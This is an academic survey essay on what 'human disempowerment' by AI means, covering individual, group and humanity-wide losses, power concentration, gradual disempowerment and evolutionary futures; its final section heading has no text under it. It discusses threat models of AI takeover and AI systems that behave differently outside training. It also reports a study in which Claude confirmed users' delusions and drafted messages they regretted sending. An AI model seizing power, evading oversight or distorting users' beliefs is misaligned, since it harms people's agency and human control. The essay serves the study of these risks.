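# Individual, group and species-level senses of human disempowerment

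## Power, disempowerment and four test cases

Human disempowerment is a loss or shortfall of power among human beings. In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), the phrase usually refers to a future in which AI systems do most of the work and make most of the decisions, and people have less influence as a result. Writers disagree about how likely that is, and they use the phrase in different senses. Some mean that individuals, such as workers or voters, can no longer affect the conditions of their own lives. Others mean that a class or nation loses power to another, or that humanity as a whole loses its influence over the course of civilisation. Any of these losses can happen without the others, so whether people count as disempowered often depends on how the term is defined.

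### Power-to and power-over

Political theorists work with two main ideas of power. Power-to is an agent's capacity to bring about a range of outcomes it might want. Someone with a car, a licence and money for fuel can take a job in the next town or visit her sister on Sunday, and she has that power even when she isn't driving. Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, traces this idea back to Thomas Hobbes and treats the philosopher Peter Morriss's definition, a capacity to effect outcomes, as the model modern version. People depend on one another for most of what they can do. The driver, for example, needs roads and mechanics. Morriss, in *A response to Pamela Pansardi*, accepts that this dependence is important in substance but says it does not change the concept of power as an ability.

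Power-over is an agent's ability to get others to do what they would otherwise not do. The sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out his will despite resistance. A landlord who can raise the rent over his tenants' protests has power in this sense. The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, focused on the difference one person makes to another's conduct, whether or not there is resistance. He imagines a man on a street corner who "commands" drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but nobody would say he has power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman does have power over drivers when he directs them left at a junction where most would otherwise go straight.

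Dahl made this into a measure. Let p₁ be the probability that a person does something if A acts in a certain way, and p₂ the probability that the person does it if A does not. A's power over that person, for that response and by those means, is M = p₁ − p₂. His example is a student, Jones, who has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request does not change that chance, so M is 0. If a threat to fail Jones raises it to 99 in a hundred, M is 0.98. Dahl applied the measure only to relations among people, though he counted groups, offices and governments as actors. The same calculation would work if A were an AI system.

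Theorists have long disputed whether one of these ideas reduces to the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), some treat power-over as one capacity among many, the capacity to impose one's will, while others hold that the two are different concepts. Abizadeh thinks that theorists who reduce all social power to power-over have followed Weber too closely in tying power to overcoming resistance. People also get things done with the help of others, and a group can gain power by acting together without anyone giving way.

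### Nominal and effective control

Nominal control is a formal right to decide, such as a vote, a share or a title. Effective control is the ability to change what happens by deciding differently. Dahl describes a company president who announces every new policy and immediately gets his top officials to comply, though every policy in fact comes from the head of the sales department. Dahl uses the story to argue that whoever has power must act before the others respond. The story does not quite settle who has effective control. If the president could turn a proposal down and the firm would then do something else, he has effective control and simply tends to agree with his head of sales. If his refusal would change nothing, his control is only nominal.

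Weber wrote that rulers and their staff often appear formally as the servants of the people they rule, and that this does nothing to disprove that the relationship is authoritarian.

Effective control therefore depends on what would happen if someone chose otherwise. In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, Abizadeh (2025) proposes a test along these lines, by which an agent has power over an outcome if it would occur were the agent to favour it. A mafia boss whose men anticipate his wishes passes, although he never gives an order. So does John Stuart Mill, who had legal power over his wife and deplored having it. The political philosopher Brian Barry distinguished people who do well by exercising power from people who merely benefit from what others do. Abizadeh disputes where Barry drew that line, which would place the mafia boss among those who merely benefit. But on Abizadeh's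 test too, a person who gets what she wants has no power over a matter if a change in her wishes would make no difference to it. Someone whom an AI system looked after well, but who could not alter its course, would be in that position.

### Three forms of human disempowerment

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales applies these ideas to AI takeover, a future in which AI systems actively seize power. He distinguishes three things that could happen to people as a result.

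Bales uses "domination" to mean illegitimate power over someone. He specifies illegitimate power because having power over someone is often harmless. A good basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but does so with the team's consent and for the players' benefit, and it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them. An AI system that could direct people's actions without regard to their interests would be a different matter, plausibly even if it never used that ability. A theory of freedom is built on the idea that unused power can matter in this way, but Bales concentrates on cases in which AI systems use their power.

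Incapacitation is the loss of the power-to that people need for a decent daily life: getting food and shelter, forming relationships, and doing something they find meaningful. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence, as a species, over the decisions that shape civilisation, and it comes in degrees.

Only disenfranchisement is about humanity as a whole. Domination and incapacitation happen to particular people, and if they happened to everybody, the result would still be many individual losses. In Bales's discussion of dictatorship, one human who ruled the world by whim could dominate and incapacitate everyone else, but humanity would not be disenfranchised, because a human would still be deciding where civilisation goes. A more descriptive name for disenfranchisement is humanity-wide disempowerment, since humans taken together lose influence over the course of civilisation, whichever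 of them held it. The dictator instead brings about power concentration, in which a small number of humans gain power at the expense of most others.

Bales also warns against quickly inferring that humans lose power when AI systems gain it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains power-to, and so do the patients. Severe losses for humanity become more plausible if some AI systems have long-term, large-scale goals, since these would give them a reason to take nearly all resources or to steer civilisation themselves. Bales considers the existing arguments for such strong premises speculative and the matter unsettled.

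### The gradual disempowerment thesis

People could also lose influence to AI without a takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen through many ordinary decisions to replace people with something cheaper or better, even if no AI system seeks power.

Kulveit and colleagues begin with the present, in which economies, states and cultures give people a fair amount of what they want, though nothing guarantees this. This is partly because people deliberately influence these systems by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, but they put more weight on the systems' inability to run without people. In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of GDP, and payments for labour have stayed at around 60% for over a century. Firms make what people want because people have money to spend, which they get mainly by doing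 work that firms need.

States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that impoverishes its citizens loses revenue, and if it turns on them, they may revolt or troops from the same population may refuse orders. Cultures also depend on people's attention, since customs and ideologies survive only if people adopt them and pass them on. Those that ruin their communities tend to disappear with them.

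AI that can do all this work removes the need for people. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that does not, and a state that relies on human soldiers and administrators falls behind its rivals. As wages shrink, people count for less as customers. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to keep its citizens productive or to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to rentier states, which live on sources such as oil revenue and answer less to their populations. Once AI systems produce, select and consume much of culture, an ideology could persist and spread even if it did people serious harm.

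Kulveit and colleagues argue that the healthier parts of society may not be able to correct the others, because a repair in one place can put more strain on another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can still buy what they need, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on them, so the problem has moved from the economy to politics. Companies that profit from automation can also spend their money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. As people lose influence over the economy, politics or culture, they lose some of their means of correcting the other two. In the end they cannot command resources or influence outcomes, and may be unable to keep themselves alive.

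Kulveit and colleagues predict that humanity as a whole will lose power, which they contrast with the more familiar worry that AI will concentrate power in a small group of humans. Their comparison with rentier states, however, mainly supports a prediction of power concentration, because the rulers of an oil state have plenty of effective control while their subjects lack it. For humanity-wide disempowerment, owners and officials have to lose control as well. The argument that they will relies on competition, which penalises anyone who keeps decisions in human hands, and on the expectation that AI labour will be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for people to supervise. A reader who doubts either of these could accept most of the remaining steps and still expect a human elite to end up in charge.

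*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes the thesis and a related scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and identifies an assumption common to such accounts, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose influence. This assumption matters because if progress stopped before machines could replace people in most roles, economies and states would still need people, and much of the protection that Kulveit and colleagues describe would remain.

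### The test cases

Four imagined cases help to keep these losses apart. They are deliberately simple, and none of them is a forecast.

In the owner rule case, a thousand people own and direct all advanced AI, and everyone else has no influence. The AI is aligned, meaning it reliably does what the people controlling it intend.

In the paper control case, every adult has an equal vote and an equal share in the AI systems, but no vote changes much of what the systems do. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar situation in which people are sovereign in name and still vote, but the important decisions have little to do with citizens or even politicians.

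In the shrinking share case, humans can do ten times as much as before, but their share of all resources falls from 100% to 1%. If what people can do rises in step with the resources they hold, the total must have grown a thousandfold. Bales gives a similar example, in which humanity keeps most of Earth's resources and AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. He counts this as disenfranchisement but leaves it somewhat open whether "disempowerment" is the right word.

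In AI rule, AI systems make the decisions that shape civilisation and no human can overrule them. The case does not specify how well people live.

In ordinary speech, one could call any of these cases disempowerment, but different people lose different things in each.

| Case | Who loses | What they lose | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner rule | Everyone except the thousand owners | Influence over their society | Some humans still direct the AI |
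| Paper control | Every adult, equally | Effective control | Equal votes and shares |
| Shrinking share | Humans, relative to AI systems | Their share of resources | Ten times their earlier power-to |
| AI rule | All humans, former rulers included | Their say over the course of civilisation | Possibly a comfortable daily life |

Dahl remarked that saying the President has some power over Congress is not very useful without also saying by what means, over which actions and how much. Similarly, a claim about disempowerment needs to specify at least whose power has fallen and the baseline, which is the state of affairs used for comparison.

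In owner rule, whether humans are disempowered depends on whether we mean individuals or humanity as a whole. Most individuals have lost nearly all their influence, but humans taken together still decide what happens. In shrinking share, it depends on the comparison, since people are far more powerful than their grandparents but far less powerful than the AI systems around them. In paper control, people have lost power if their votes used to change a good deal. If voters never had much effect on how technology and markets developed, they may be no worse off than before, though they have less influence than equal votes and shares seem to promise.

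Both details also matter under AI rule. Bales notes that a cruel dictator losing control of society differs from the loss of democratic control. If AI systems displaced such a dictator, humanity would lose its influence over civilisation, but the dictator's subjects would not lose any because they had none to begin with.

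## Losses to individuals, to groups and to humanity as a whole

To sort out cases like that of the displaced dictator, it helps to define the loss separately for each subject that can suffer it.

At the individual level, a person loses power when she can bring about less than she could at the baseline, in her own life or in public affairs. At the group level, the members of a class, profession or nation lose power they had by acting together, including by jointly refusing to act. Humanity-wide disempowerment is a loss of power by the species as a whole.

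A loss of power at one level does not imply a loss at the others. Suppose everyone alive gets an AI system that treats her illnesses, teaches her children and runs her business well, while governments hand defence, energy and research to AI systems that nobody can overrule. Each individual can do more in her own life, but humanity has lost its influence over where civilisation goes. Under owner rule, humanity keeps control while nearly everyone loses influence. Groups can also fare differently from their members. A country that introduces conscription may gain power because it can now defend its borders, while each conscript loses most of his say over how he spends his days.

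Every person is part of humanity, so if humans together had no influence over the course of civilisation, no person or group would have any either. Even then, a person might have more control over her own life than before.

### Cohen's locked room

Each person in a group may be able to do something that they could not all do. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued this in *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983), a paper on whether workers under capitalism are forced to sell their labour. A defender of capitalism can point out that a determined worker can leave the working class, for example by saving up and opening a shop. Cohen accepted that each worker could leave, but denied that they all could.

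Cohen's argument uses an imaginary prison, which Schmidt (2020) examines at length in *Does collective unfreedom matter?*. Ten people are in a room with a heavy locked door and one key, which lies nearer to some of them than to others. Anyone who takes the key to the door can get out, but the jailer has fitted the door with sensors so that it opens just wide enough for one person and then closes for good. None of the ten tries to get the key.

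Each of the ten prisoners is free to leave, since nobody would stop her, but no two of them can both leave. Each prisoner's freedom lasts only until one of the others leaves. Cohen concluded that the prisoners are individually free but collectively unfree, and he thought the same of the working class.

Ehring (2020), in *Are Workers Forced to Work?*, describes Cohen's point as an ambiguity in the word "proletariat", which can refer to each worker separately (the distributive sense) or to all workers together (the collective sense). On Cohen's analysis, workers need not be forced to sell their labour in the distributive sense, but they are forced to in the collective sense.

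A defence of owner rule could easily confuse the two senses. Suppose the thousand places were filled every year by a lottery open to all adults. Anyone could become an owner, but only a thousand people could be owners at a time, and the billions who were not chosen would have no influence that year.

People also make the opposite mistake of assuming that what is true of a whole is true of its members. Humanity has walked on the Moon, though almost no human being has. Similarly, "humans control AI" is true in owner rule, because a thousand humans are enough to make it true. A company or government that promises human control of AI therefore promises very little to any particular person until it specifies which humans it means. The fact that hardly any single person could change the course of events also doesn't mean that humanity has lost control. Voters in a large democracy together decide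 who governs, even though one vote almost never decides an election.

### Objections to Cohen

The philosopher George Brenkert denied that each worker is free to leave the working class. Cohen (1985), in *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?*, replied that any one worker can still leave because there are more ways out than workers trying to take them. That could stop being true if AI made it harder to earn a living from a shop or a profession just as more people needed to. Many workers would then be unable to leave even one at a time, so the loss would be individual as well as collective.

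John Gray objected that Cohen's reasoning would make telephone subscribers unfree, because they cannot all make a call at once, yet it would be absurd to say that the telephone system oppresses them. Gray is right that a group whose members cannot all do something together has not necessarily lost anything important. But the prisoners' case is different, because a prisoner who walks out shuts the other nine in for ever, whereas a caller who finds the lines busy can try again in ten minutes.

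Schmidt accepts that something is wrong in the room but sees no need for a separate kind of collective unfreedom. He thinks a society's freedom is the sum of its members' freedom, partly because freedom is valuable for individuals. He also points out that everyone belongs to many groups, including a class, perhaps a church, the fans of some kind of music and people with the same surname. Anyone who counts the freedom of groups separately therefore has to explain which groups to include.

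To defend this position, Schmidt has to find something that each prisoner lacks. He compares Cohen's room with one where all the prisoners can leave, one after another. Each prisoner has an exit in both rooms, but in Cohen's room any of the others could take it away by leaving first. Even if everyone stays put, each prisoner is subject to the others' power to interfere at will, which Schmidt calls domination.

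Matthew Kramer argues instead that an exit is worth less if using it traps nine other people. Schmidt answers with a variant in which an innocent woman shares the room with nine convicted criminals. If anyone leaves, the remaining criminals serve the sentences they deserve, but the woman, if she is still there, stays for life. She must also wait two hours before she may leave. Her leaving would wrong nobody, so Kramer's explanation implies that nothing is wrong with her situation. Schmidt's explanation handles this case better, because for those two hours her whole future depends on what nine other people choose to do.

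Frank Hindriks disputes that the prisoners can be free or unfree as a group. He would apply those words only to groups that can make decisions, such as companies and states, and the prisoners are just ten people in the same room. His objection is a bigger problem for claims about humanity, which has no body that decides on its behalf, than for claims about a trade union.

The objections concern how to describe the prisoners' loss and whether it belongs to the group or to its members. None of them justifies inferring "all could" from "each could". Under any of these descriptions, checking each person's options separately is not enough to find out whether a group has lost power.

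### Situational disempowerment in conversations with AI

Evidence about individuals has begun to appear. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They looked for what they call situational disempowerment, which a person undergoes to the extent that she holds false beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that are not authentically her own, or acts against her values. In one of their examples, someone wants to save a forest from developers but is short of time, so she asks an AI assistant to write her comment to the authorities. If the comment misstates her position, she is disempowered in this sense, even though she could have written it herself.

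Situational disempowerment therefore differs from a loss of power-to. A prisoner who understands his circumstances and acts on his own values counts as situationally empowered, though he can bring about very little. A person who has satellite navigation but can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill without becoming disempowered.

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations. A small model first removed conversations that had little relevance, such as purely technical requests, or in which the user had malicious aims. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". Since a transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, the ratings mainly concern the potential for disempowerment, for example whether the assistant confirmed delusions or the user left moral judgments or personal decisions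 to it.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgments and for distorted actions was rarer, but each still appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up roughly 40% of all use.

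Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. They found that people had adopted and acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and had taken actions that went against their values in 0.018%. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". They found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgments. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

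The percentages are small, but they apply to a very large number of conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. The ratings are rough, because the model's rating was within one step of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but on a four-step scale a one-step error could confuse "moderate" with "severe".

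User satisfaction was a poor guide to disempowerment. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which people had come to believe something false. Ratings were below average when users had acted against their values, probably because many had noticed and regretted it.

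The study provides little evidence about how power is distributed in society. It covers one company's product, takes its main sample from a single week and treats each conversation separately. It has no comparison group of people who took the same questions to a friend or a search engine, so it cannot show whether the assistant left its users worse off, or by how much. It also cannot detect losses that happen outside the conversation. A nurse might get excellent advice from Claude every evening while her hospital prepares to replace her, and no transcript would show that she and her colleagues were about to lose their bargaining power.

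Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the society-wide loss described in *Gradual Disempowerment* would be more structural and more permanent. They suggest a possible link between the two kinds of loss, though their study does not test it. People working with AI assistants may outcompete people working alone, and if their work reflects their own values less faithfully, a growing share of what the economy and culture produce could drift away from what people care about.

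### How groups hold power and lose it

Groups often hold power through leverage, the ability to withhold something others need. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), Stead and Hobbs list people's labour, spending, military service and cooperation with government as sources of leverage. They call it "human redundancy" when automation makes all of these unnecessary.

A strike shows why this kind of power belongs to a group. If a factory has 100 workers but can run with 60, one worker staying home changes nothing, while 41 staying home stops production. If new machines let the factory run with ten workers, a strike needs 91 people to stop production, and once the factory can run with no workers, no strike can stop it. Schmidt could describe this as a loss to each worker, who can no longer take part in an effective strike. But looking at what each worker could achieve alone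 would not reveal the loss, because no worker could stop production alone even before the new machines.

The soldiers, officials and taxpayers on whom states depend, as Kulveit and colleagues describe, have the same sort of leverage. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, argues in *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that the need for willing helpers also limits what ambitious people can do. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. With enough capable AI, a small group could run projects on that scale without persuading anyone else that they were a good idea.

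A group can lose leverage while its members grow richer. Suppose a city automates its trains and, to avoid a dispute, gives every driver a pension worth twice their wages. Each driver has more money and more free time, so as an individual each can do more than before. As a group, the drivers can no longer halt the city by refusing to work. If a later council halves the pensions, they can only complain and vote.

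In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar applies this reasoning to whole populations. She expects some of the wealth that AI creates to be redistributed, but thinks people would still depend on the good intentions of the state. Like Kulveit and colleagues, she compares this with countries that live on natural resources. By her rough figures, oil provides about 70% of state revenue in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea, where ordinary people have little political say. Norway gets around 30% of its revenue from oil and is a healthy democracy. This may be because its institutions were strong enough before the oil money arrived, or because 30% is too little to do the damage, and three examples are too few to tell which. If the share of revenue is what matters, the comparison is worrying, because Hadshar expects nearly all revenue to come from AI eventually.

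Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar, objected that democracies already give the vote to retired and unemployed people, whose labour nobody needs. Hadshar agreed that ideals have some influence, but did not want to rely on them alone. She said that most people do not live in democracies, and that beliefs about who deserves a vote could change quickly once AI produces much of what people read. One could add that today's pensioners have working children and live under governments that depend on workers, so their position does not show what would happen if almost nobody's labour were needed.

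Nations have leverage over one another through trade, alliances and armed force, and a nation can lose it without becoming poorer. *Extreme power concentration* describes a scenario in which a country or company gains a temporary monopoly on advanced AI and grows so fast that it ends up with more than 99% of the world's resources. Other countries might keep or improve their living standards, but few of their decisions would matter to the leader. Hadshar considers this scenario speculative because it requires a very large and lasting lead.

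### Power concentration

If workers, soldiers and smaller nations all lose their leverage, someone else may gain what they lose. Stead and Hobbs define extreme AI-driven power concentration by three conditions:

- AI enables one actor, or a small group, to acquire power.
- The actor uses that power to severely disempower a majority of people.
- The result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

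An actor could meet the first condition by having better AI models than everyone else, by controlling the chips and data centres, or by combining AI with an existing advantage such as a police force. The resulting disempowerment may be political, economic or military, or may limit what people can know. On entrenchment, Stead and Hobbs observe that rulers have always needed a coalition of generals, officials and intelligence chiefs, any of whom might turn on them. Loyal AI systems could do the coalition's work, which would remove this check.

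The definition is narrower than power concentration. If a few companies gained enormous power that voters could still take back at the next election, the third condition would not hold. The second condition excludes a group that could disempower everyone but never does, although on Schmidt's account of the locked room, that unused power is already a loss of freedom. The definition is also hard to apply to people who already have little political power. *Extreme power concentration* estimates that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, so a majority of the world already lacks an effective vote, and one has to say what further power AI would take from them.

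These conditions can hold without a coup. Hadshar's example is a future United States that still has elections. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates with help from technology companies' AI systems, which favour candidates friendly to those companies. Nobody has a job, so the candidates compete to offer the most generous state payments. Voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what everyone else hears and believes.

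In this story, people keep nominal control and gain wealth, but they lose effective control to identifiable human beings. Hadshar thinks military power grabs are a serious danger too, but she expects wealth and the manipulation of information to play a large part, probably in combination. She offers the story as an illustration, and if AI stopped improving now, she would expect only moderate concentration, within the range of historical precedent. *Extreme power concentration* also lists reasons power might stay spread out. For example, competition could put equally good AI in many hands, and the people and institutions that have power today will try hard to keep it.

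### Diffusion away from all humans

Most people could lose power without other people gaining it. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) described two ways communities could lose the ability to govern themselves. Power could concentrate in what sociologists had named the "coding elite", made up of software developers, technology executives, investors and computer science professors, or it could diffuse away from humans altogether. When they wrote, systems that pursue goals over long periods without human intervention had barely reached the public, so they were trying to anticipate harms.

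Chan and colleagues argued that diffusion could happen through a deliberate choice, such as letting an AI system set taxes, or gradually, as separate organisations each handed over more of their work. In the gradual case, each organisation may add too little risk to worry about. Cohen's faulty inference applies to this danger too. Any one ministry, bank or hospital could hand its decisions to AI without changing who steers civilisation, but it does not follow that all of them could do so together.

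They gave several reasons why people might be unable to take the power back. It is hard to specify what an AI system should aim for, and a system that behaves well in training may behave differently elsewhere. It would also be hard to understand a long series of connected decisions by examining them one at a time. They held that self-government requires citizens to know why a decision was made, so people could lose some self-government even if the systems decided well.

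Concentration and diffusion begin in much the same way, with AI doing work that used to give ordinary people leverage. Someone who has lost her job and whose vote no longer counts for much may not be able to tell which is happening. They differ in whether any human could still change the outcome by deciding differently. Both can also happen in part, for example if a few people control the army while nobody controls the economy.

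Concentration of power could turn into humanity-wide disempowerment if the rulers came to depend on systems they did not understand. *Extreme power concentration* imagines a company whose executives steer the American government, without officials noticing, through AI systems that draft its proposals, assess its options and filter its information. If those systems began to pursue other goals, the executives might not notice either. A ruler's death could have a similar effect. Hadshar points out that an AI-run government might preserve a dictator's values permanently. If nobody could alter the system after he died, no living person would have any influence over its direction, even though a human had chosen it.

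Change in the other direction is also possible, with control returning to humans, but only to a few of them. An army and a civil service that run on AI, with little effective human control, would give great power to anyone who could take command of them. A small group might do so by hacking the systems, or by having secretly trained them to be loyal to it.

### The test cases by level

Of the four test cases, only owner rule is a case of power concentration. The table shows who loses power in each.

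| Case | Individuals | Groups | Humanity as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner rule | Nearly all lose influence; a thousand gain it | All except the owners lose their leverage | Keeps control |
| Paper control | Lose effective control, if their votes used to count | Can no longer change much by voting together | Loses most of its influence |
| Shrinking share | Can do more, on average | Lose leverage if AI systems no longer need them | Can do more, but has a far smaller share of resources |
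| AI rule | Lose any say over civilisation; daily life may improve | Cannot overrule the AI systems, even by acting together | Loses its influence |

Paper control counts as humanity losing control, and so belongs in this table, only if "No vote changes much" means that the result of a vote makes no difference. In that case, even if nine-tenths of all adults voted to change what the AI systems do, the systems would carry on much as before. The phrase could also mean that no single ballot makes a difference, but that is true in every large democracy and is compatible with the voters being fully in charge.

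## Humanity's collective control over its own history

Anyone who warns that humanity will lose its influence over civilisation assumes that humanity has such influence now, which several writers doubt. *The Ride of Our Lives* (2022) compares human history to an amusement park ride with an "ornamental steering wheel" that gives children the pleasant illusion that they are driving.

### The sceptical argument

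One can set out the doubt as a short argument:

1. A group controls its history only if its members can foresee where their choices lead, share an aim, and can coordinate to achieve it.
2. On the scale of centuries, humanity has never had that foresight, that shared aim or that coordination.
3. So humanity has never controlled its history.
4. Nobody can lose what they never had.
5. So humanity cannot lose control of its history to AI.

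The economist Robin Hanson defends something close to the second premise. In *Humanity Can’t Steer Its Future Much*, he compares humanity to someone clinging to a log in river rapids at night, who may be able to swim clear of a rock but cannot choose which river to be in. People coordinate less well over larger distances and longer times, and organisations rarely plan more than a decade ahead. Hanson thinks today's world is very nearly what it would have been if our distant ancestors had never tried to influence it.

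In *No One Rules The World*, Hanson argues that people mostly act locally for their own ends, and that the combined result can be one most of them dislike. New technology, for example, has mostly appeared whenever someone somewhere wanted it enough, whatever the rest of the world thought. Audiences at his talks often ask how a future that most people would dislike could come about, and he thinks they assume that social outcomes are a weighted average of what individuals want.

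### Evolutionary futures

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses the term "evolutionary future" for the outcome that Hanson's audiences find hard to believe, in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future could still be good. It is evolutionary if the world differs, persistently and significantly, from what the dominant actors would have made of it if they could have chosen before the competition began. A compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied counts as chosen, and so does a world with markets and elections, if people set up that competition on purpose.

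Assadi's main historical example is the spread of agriculture. Farming produced more food per acre than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support more people. When growing populations fought over land, the farmers tended to win. The hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, and Assadi thinks that most people, given the choice, would probably not have destroyed the older way of life. The writer Jared Diamond called agriculture the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity.

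We can only guess what Stone Age people would have chosen, and some may have valued things about farming other than its effects on health. But even if most would have welcomed farming, nobody could have made that decision for everyone.

Many countries survive today despite restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which Assadi considers a competitive disadvantage. He gives two reasons why competition might matter more in the future. First, if there is a limit to the wealth people can get from a fixed stock of resources, population growth could eventually push incomes back to subsistence, leaving people little to spend on anything but survival. Second, technology now changes so quickly that a practice seldom has time to drive out its rivals before conditions change again. If progress slowed, more competitive practices would have time to displace the others.

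In one of Assadi's hypothetical cases, digital minds that can copy and modify themselves come to do most of the world's work and make most of its decisions. Competition favours the minds that work hardest, and over many generations their goals change into something almost nobody at the start would have wanted.

### Three ways out and a lower bound

Assadi describes three conditions under which people could escape such a future. The first is a world government, which could ban practices that bring a military or economic advantage but do harm in the long run. The second is strong coordination among many independent actors. In the 1970s, for example, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They policed the system without an outside authority. The third is a strong defensive advantage,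 which lets a community ignore its competitors because they cannot conquer it. Hunter-gatherers on remote islands had this protection until farming peoples learned to cross the ocean.

Assadi assumes that without any of these conditions an evolutionary future is inevitable. Its probability must then be at least as high as the probability that all three are missing:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

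Suppose, for illustration, that someone puts these three probabilities at 70%, 60% and 50%. They should then think an evolutionary future at least 21% likely (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21). The probability could be higher because a way out might exist and still fail. A world government might never use its power to restrain competition, or it might break up. Assadi notes that even a world government that lasted a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth can support life.

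The calculation also leaves out the chance that humanity dies out or that uncontrolled AI seizes power first. If she puts that chance at 10%, the bound falls to 0.9 × 0.21, or about 19%.

Assadi argues that a person needs some very confident beliefs to dismiss the possibility, though he does not defend any particular numbers. Someone who gives each way out an 80% chance of arriving if the earlier ones have failed gets a bound of only 0.8%, but to be that confident of avoiding an evolutionary future, she must also believe that the ways out would work. The bound is weaker for anyone who doubts that competition would inevitably prevail when all three conditions are missing. If she thinks it would prevail only half the time, the 21% drops to 10.5%.

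On Assadi's definition, humanity chooses its future even if only one group of people ever sets the goals of the AI systems that run civilisation. By that standard, the thousand owners in the owner rule case could choose humanity's future on behalf of billions of people who had no say. Humanity could therefore escape an evolutionary future even if power were extremely concentrated. Assadi also warns that working towards a world government raises the risk of a global tyranny.

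### Worse outcomes and less freedom to choose

In *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*, Ben Garfinkel, who supervised Assadi's research, observes that people increasingly describe the danger as "humanity losing control of its future". He thinks the sceptic is right about the phrase but that the fears behind it are still valid. Nobody decided that farming would replace foraging, that slavery would become common or that social hierarchies would become more rigid. He argues that no generation really gets to choose the future as long as competition is strong or cultures drift at random.

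Garfinkel suggests more precise versions of the worry. Even the most powerful individuals might have unusually little influence over their lives and surroundings, future people might be unusually dissatisfied with their world, or humanity might miss a rare opportunity to take control of its future for the first time. He thinks all of these could happen even if AI systems did roughly what their users intended. He compares a missed opportunity to the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which failed for political rather than technical reasons.

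In the discussion that followed, Garfinkel distinguished "Will the outcome be worse?" from "Will we have less freedom to choose the outcome?" AI could turn out much worse by our values than farming did by the values of hunter-gatherers, but that would not mean we had less freedom to choose than they did. He made a similar point with the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in a simulated world. Those people may have only slightly less control over the long-run future than hunter-gatherers had twenty thousand years ago, but they have far less control over their own lives. The sceptical argument concerns only the freedom to choose, so someone who accepts it can still expect AI to make the future much worse.

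Hanson also disputes part of the fear about outcomes, namely many people's worry that AI systems will have values that present-day humans would reject. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025) responds to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that training an AI system reveals little about what goals it will have once it is powerful. Hanson objects that the same reasoning applies to any descendants changed by selection or training, including human ones. Values were drifting long before AI, and he sees no reason for people who fear value drift to focus on machines.

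One common reply to Hanson is that AI may change faster than people do. He answers that human culture changes quickly too, and that the number of events creatures live through may matter more than the number of years. Another common reply is that human desires are harder to reshape than an AI system's. Hanson thinks culture makes people very pliable, but Garfinkel disagrees, because human biology creates at least strong biases towards certain values, which an AI system need not share. One participant in the discussion of Garfinkel's post added that human values 150,000 years ago do not seem so different from ours on a more absolute scale.

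Garfinkel also doubts that changes in values have driven much of history. People did not take up farming because they had come to like hierarchy more or had become more willing to risk disease. Their values largely changed after their technology and economy did. Another participant offered a counterexample. For centuries, vegetarianism has been far more common in India than in China, even southern China, where the climate and crops are more like India's. Garfinkel accepted that such differences can be important and lasting, but thought that technology and economics matter more over long periods.

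Hanson gives a good reason to worry about the values of human descendants as well as those of machines, but he does not show that the two dangers are equally large. If biology has kept human values within limits so far, AI could lead to values well outside them.

### Smallpox, ozone and nuclear weapons

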